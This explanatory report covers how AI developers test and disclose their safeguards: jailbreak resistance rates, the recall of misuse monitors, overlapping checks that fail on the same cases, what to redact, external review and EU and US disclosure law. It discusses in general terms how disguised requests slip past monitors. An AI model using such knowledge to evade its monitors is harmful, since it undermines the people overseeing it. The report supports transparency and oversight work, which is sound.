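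Safeguard test results from a previous model may not apply to a new one, even when the design is the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Reusing the design is reasonable, but OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns they read differ. The classifiers on GPT-6 Sol are therefore new, and a recall figure for GPT-5.6 doesn't establish how well they work. OpenAI did test the new models' own refusals. In a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8 percent and Astra 91.5 percent, which shows how much results can vary within one family.

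A claim such as "Our monitor catches 95 percent of misuse" depends on which requests the developer put in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 98 percent of crude harmful requests and 60 percent of carefully disguised ones. Its recall is 79 percent on a test set with equal numbers of each, about 96 percent on real traffic if 95 percent of the harmful requests are crude, and 60 percent against an attacker who disguises every request. All three figures are correct, but the last matters most for severe harm.

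A recall figure for the whole system can also conceal how little one check adds to another. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 74.9 percent of harmful prompts, 79.8 percent of harmful outputs and 80.6 percent overall. If these figures describe the same conversations, and the two checks missed items independently, together they would have missed only

$$0.251 \times 0.202 \approx 0.051,$$

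or about 5 percent. The system actually missed 19.4 percent, so the checks seem to fail on mostly the same cases. The test sets may differ, in which case the comparison doesn't hold, and a developer should say whether they do.

### What to leave out of the public version

OpenAI is right in principle to keep the most sensitive details in its internal Safeguards Report. A working jailbreak, the exact wording of the policy, the test prompts and the topics a monitor tends to miss would save an attacker time.

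Most fields in the form don't carry this danger. An attacker gets little practical help from knowing that six people searched for 600 hours, or from a trial's confidence interval. Recall figures are a closer call, because they show which subject has the weaker monitor, but OpenAI publishes them anyway. For each detail, a developer could ask whether a competent attacker who knew it would need fewer hours. If not, fear of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold it.

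Outsiders still cannot check some claims. OpenAI's 2025 card has a single paragraph on protecting the model from theft. AI Lab Watch calls it "vacuous" and adds that even a clear claim to have met OpenAI's security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". More detail might let outsiders check the claim, but it might also help someone steal the model.

The obvious way around this is to let outside reviewers see the full text. OpenAI has taken some steps toward this by giving selected third parties threat scenarios that it considers too hazardous to publish. Those third parties helped develop new tests. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, also received non-public background information for its evaluation of GPT-5's autonomy. According to OpenAI, METR believes that this information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it was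 in earlier evaluations.

The same case shows the limits of review. Much of what METR received was assertions from OpenAI, such as that no known evidence contradicted METR's results. Even a reviewer who asks good questions depends on truthful answers. METR also noted that by the time it got access, the best time to act on any serious risks from internal use or theft would already have passed.

Companies object that every additional reader could leak the report and that reviewers may have commercial ties to competitors. A developer under pressure to release may also resent a month's delay for review. Sceptics can object that a reviewer the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, and that the public ends up having to trust two organisations instead of one.

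These objections are better reasons to limit review than to forgo it. Reviewers could read the report on the developer's premises, so no copy leaves the building. Someone other than the developer could choose the reviewers from an agreed list. They would answer fixed questions, such as whether the public bound follows from the full evidence and whether the developer left out any serious known fault. The developer would publish their answers unedited, including answers such as "we did not have time to check". This wouldn't tell the public everything, but it would make publishing a misleading summary much riskier for the developer.

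### What the law requires

The EU's rules give the regulator more information than the public. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that companies that sign the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. The report covers how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Following the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

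*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the provider to justify in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These two requirements correspond closely to the estimate and trigger fields in the form above. The provider must also publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

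California requires more public disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the main duties under the state's SB 53: a published framework for managing catastrophic risk, public transparency reports that summarise risk assessments and third-party evaluations, and regular summaries of internal risk assessments sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

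*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain large-scale harms. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

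The ban on misleading statements could perversely encourage vague ones. A cautious lawyer might prefer "the risk is low" to a specific figure like "600 hours" because the figure is easier to check and prove false. The good-faith exception should reduce this worry for developers who report their evidence honestly.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach in many respects but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

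| Rules | Dates | What the government receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | In force from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A Model Report before the model goes on the market; reports of serious incidents, within two days for critical infrastructure and five for cybersecurity breaches | A summary, where needed |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force from 1 January 2026 | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | A framework, and a transparency report for each new model |
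| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework |

The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and the Californian dates from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Complying with California's law may not be enough in Illinois, so a developer should also check the official text and status of that state's SB 315 for any disclosure or audit duties.

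The European, Californian and New York rules don't require the seven fields, so a developer could probably comply with much vaguer entries. It could also write each entry once in full, give that version to reviewers and regulators who are entitled to it, and remove only the hazardous details for the public. Writing a separate document for each audience would make contradictions more likely.

### When an entry has to change

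Alder should revise an entry as soon as its trigger occurs. It should also revise the entry when it changes the model, a monitor, the policy or the group of people with access, because the existing evidence then applies to an earlier system. A review date on every entry, perhaps six months after the last test, would catch evidence that new attack methods have made outdated. The EU code similarly calls for providers to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

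Corrections need dates as well. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI marked a table in the Astra card to show that it had revised the model's health scores after finding a misconfiguration. A reader who had relied on the old scores could see when and why they changed. OpenAI also publishes some updates as separate addenda, which its *Deployment safety* page lists among the new cards, so someone who returns only to the original card could miss them. For remaining risks, changing the entry itself and keeping the earlier wording visible below it would be safer.

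A newly discovered jailbreak makes disclosure harder to time, because announcing it before the fix could encourage attackers to look for it. Alder could tell regulators and reviewers immediately and hold back the technical details, but it shouldn't leave "no universal jailbreak found" on its website. It could replace that sentence with "Alder is reassessing this entry" on the day it confirms the attack, and publish the hours, severity and time to repair once the fix works.
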